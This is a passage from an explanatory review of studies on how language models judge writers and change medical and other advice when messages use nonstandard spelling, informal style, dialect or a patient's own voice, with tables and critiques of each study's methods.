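The spelling has doubled the probability that the writer is a minor, but an adult is still more likely. If the writer asks how much paracetamol to take, the answer depends on age and weight. Guessing either from "sooo" would be reckless, so the model should ask. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) suggests that an uncertain medical system could ask the patient for clarification. A system that asks everyone the same question would satisfy both positions.

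### What models infer from spelling

Models often rate writers more harshly for nonstandard spelling than people do. Nguyen and Rosseel's tweet study covered 70 pairs and seven kinds of nonstandard spelling, with 9,114 ratings from 217 people born in the UK. It tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Formality and carefulness were rated from 0 to 100, and age was guessed in years. The table shows how far the average rating fell when a nonstandard spelling replaced the standard one.

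| Spelling | Formality: people | Formality: GPT-5 | Carefulness: people | Carefulness: GPT-5 | Age: people | Age: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter repetition ("funnnn") | 45 | 40 | 37 | 60 | 13 | 12 |
| Missing vowels ("wknd") | 49 | 36 | 43 | 60 | 13 | 12 |
| Number for letters ("l8") | 56 | 49 | 34 | 62 | 12 | 13 |
| Swapped letters ("certianly") | 30 | 33 | 50 | 72 | 8 | 11 |

People and GPT-5 both judged a typo more careless than a stretched word. But for each of these spellings, GPT-5 lowered its carefulness rating about 18 to 27 points more than people did.

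GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, but a simple program that gave every standard spelling a high score and every nonstandard one a low score reached 0.72. The correlation for the size of the drop, a better test of whether a model distinguishes one spelling from another, was 0.52. It fell to 0.17 when GPT-5 saw one tweet at a time, as it would in a conversation. This comparison is not quite fair, because people always saw the tweets in pairs.

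Most of the models gave the correct standard form of every nonstandard spelling, so a model can convert "nvr" to "never" and still judge the writer to be careless.

The study does not show whether such judgements are correct, because the researchers edited the tweets themselves and had no real writer whose age they could check. They also did not test whether a low rating leads to a worse answer. They leave open whether models should adapt to different social groups or treat everyone identically.

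### Does medical advice change?

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 61 questions from cancer patients' cases and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways. They gave the altered questions to some older models, namely GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Another model then extracted from each reply whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or be given a test or other resource.

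Two of the changes affected style directly. The "colourful" version added exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really", and the "uncertain" version added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe". The table covers the question about managing at home, and its figures are percentage points above a baseline from repeated runs of the original message. Clinicians' judgements, available for 60 to 80 percent of the cases, determined which advice was wrong.

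| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The results for extra spaces and lower case are the clearest evidence of a fault, since those changes keep every word. Colourful language had the largest effect, but that result is harder to interpret. A patient whose pain is "really" bad has reported something slightly different, and "maybe" makes a symptom less certain. Llama-3-8B also wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, although the researchers checked them by hand.

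Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change. A test that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift towards less care.

They also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, in four formats that included a simulated conversation. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points for all seven changes in all four formats. It is odd that accuracy fell by such similar amounts for lower case, extra spaces and swapping the patient's gender. Something common to all the altered versions, such as an extra processing step, may have contributed. Running unaltered cases through the same steps would test this.

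### Are people steadier?

Doctors may also react to a patient's style, so comparing models with people is useful. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave colourful, uncertain and original versions of 100 cases to four models and 36 medical students. Three students judged each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers conclude that style affected the models more than the students.

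Their measure makes this conclusion less secure. Mutual information measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one, but it can't be high if nearly all the answers are the same. A model that recommended managing at home in 3 percent of cases, and always gave the same answer to both versions, would score 0.19 bits. A person who was just as consistent but recommended it in 40 percent of cases would score 0.97. The actual models almost never recommended managing at home, while the students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often on average. The models' low scores could therefore partly reflect one-sided answers rather than inconsistent ones.

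The comparison is also biased against the students, because different people judged the two versions and they often disagreed even on the originals. The answers are public, so other researchers could calculate how often each group changed its advice and compare this with its ordinary disagreement.

### Errors in clinical text

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reports more reassuring results, but tests errors and missing words instead of informal style. The study covers a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes. A program added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, or removed words, each at three levels.

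Performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 scenarios (55.9 percent), where "stable" means a fall of less than 5 percent. In 15 scenarios (5.6 percent), performance fell below half its original level, which Joshi calls catastrophic.

The 270 scenarios count each classification test four times, once for each measure, such as accuracy or precision, and each question-answering test three times. With one measure per test, there are 72 results.

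| Change | Improved | Stable | Fell by 5 to 50 percent | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Similar-sounding words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The share of stable or improved results hardly changes, at 40 of 72, but the share that improved falls from 14 to 7 percent. All four catastrophic results come from removing words, which also removes information. One example deletes "icterus" from a question about a patient's "scleral icterus", or yellowed eyes, and no reader could be expected to restore it. For the other two changes, which preserve the meaning better, 32 of 48 results were stable or improved.

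Some improvements may be accidental. The expected label for an abstract about gallbladder cancer was "Digestive System Disease", but the model chose "Neoplasm" (an abnormal growth such as a tumour). It gave the expected label only after the program damaged words such as "cancer". Both labels seem reasonable, and the model scored better because the damage hid a relevant fact.

The study leaves abbreviations and word reordering to future work. It also doesn't use patients' own messages, so its results are only indirect evidence about how models handle patients' informal questions.

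### Medical cases in a patient's voice

A larger change of voice seems to do more harm. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a Gemini model retell 1,000 medical exam cases as a clinician, as a patient under financial and work pressure, and as a patient who described the illness through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5 percent of the questions correctly in the clinician's voice, 54.6 percent in the first patient's and 53.1 percent in the second patient's.

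One case concerns a patient with frontotemporal dementia. The clinical version says the patient has no hallucinations, and eight of eleven models chose the correct diagnosis, Pick's disease. In the third voice, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and eight of the eleven models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations. They seem to have treated the mention of spirits as a symptom, although the patient denied seeing any.

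Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts. But the patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added a relevant detail, such as a home remedy. On 106 questions where both patient versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, the average gap was 6.5 points (95 percent interval 2.6 to 10.5), compared with 9.6 overall. So added details and missing ages probably don't explain the whole effect. The Gemini model also wrote the patient versions with a more random setting, and Singh and colleagues do not claim that register alone caused the gap.

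### How do people write to assistants?

People write to assistants less formally than to other people. *Mind the Gap* (2025) finds that messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness and formality than messages to language models, and 5.3 percent higher for grammar. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) finds that real users wrote in spoken and formal styles about equally often, while users simulated by language models were mostly formal. A developer who tests an assistant with simulated users will probably see too few casual messages.

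These studies measure general formality. There seem to be no published figures for how often people use abbreviations, emoji, slang or stretched words when they write to an assistant. The closest is an estimate cited by Joshi that about 14 percent of health searches contain typos, but it comes from a 2004 paper by Crowell and colleagues on search queries. The usage shares in the earlier error-rate example are therefore still guesses.

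Direct comparisons between real informal questions and polished versions are also missing. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares people's own emails with versions rewritten by a language model. The rewrites were more formal and empathetic, and the greater professionalism probably helped reverse some decisions. Because tone matters in that setting, the result does not show that polishing a factual question would improve the answer. A useful study would collect informal questions with known answers, have people write standard versions, and give both to the same models.

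### Who gets the worse answers?

A small average drop in accuracy can hide a large one for some users. Suppose 90 percent of users write in a style that does not affect accuracy, while the other 10 percent write in a style that lowers it by 20 percentage points. The average drop is only 2 points. The evidence that particular groups experience such large drops varies in strength.

| Group | Evidence of unequal treatment | What is missing |
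|---|---|---|
| Women | In the patient-message study, extra spaces led to about 7 percent more errors for female patients than for male ones | Tests on newer models |
| Dialect speakers | Several studies find lower performance or biased decisions | Separation of dialect from other wording in everyday advice |
| Second-language writers | Only artificial typos and spaces, which stand in for their writing | Messages they wrote themselves |
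| Young people | Both people and models associate informal spelling with youth | Any test of whether their own messages get worse answers |

MIT News reports that the changes were more likely to alter recommendations for female patients. The paper supports this for advice about visiting a clinician, but advice about managing at home varied more for male patients. Women were still more often wrongly advised to manage at home.

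FLUKE scores were higher for Singlish than for spelling errors on all six tasks, which is one sign of a problem with dialects. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English. It also cites a study of recommendations for universities and places to live that found no significant difference between that dialect and standard American English, so the effect may depend on the task.

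Kearney and colleagues placed each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before the same questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries. For a little under half of the medical questions, Llama 3 gave Black users detectably different answers from White users. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor for the same symptoms.

These differences are often small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400, and a test on thousands of conversations can detect very slight shifts. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, which makes its answers more likely to change. More importantly, the conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their age or ethnicity. The study is good evidence that models respond to information about the user, but it can't show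 how much of that information came from style.

The accuracy gap between groups can narrow with little benefit to the group getting worse answers. When Singh and colleagues told models to ignore how the patient spoke, the gap shrank by 14 percent, but almost entirely because accuracy in the clinical voice fell by 1.3 points. Accuracy in the patient voices, which had been lower, rose by only 0.1 points. Rewriting the patient's account in clinical language before the model answered halved the gap and raised accuracy in the patient voices by 3.9 points.
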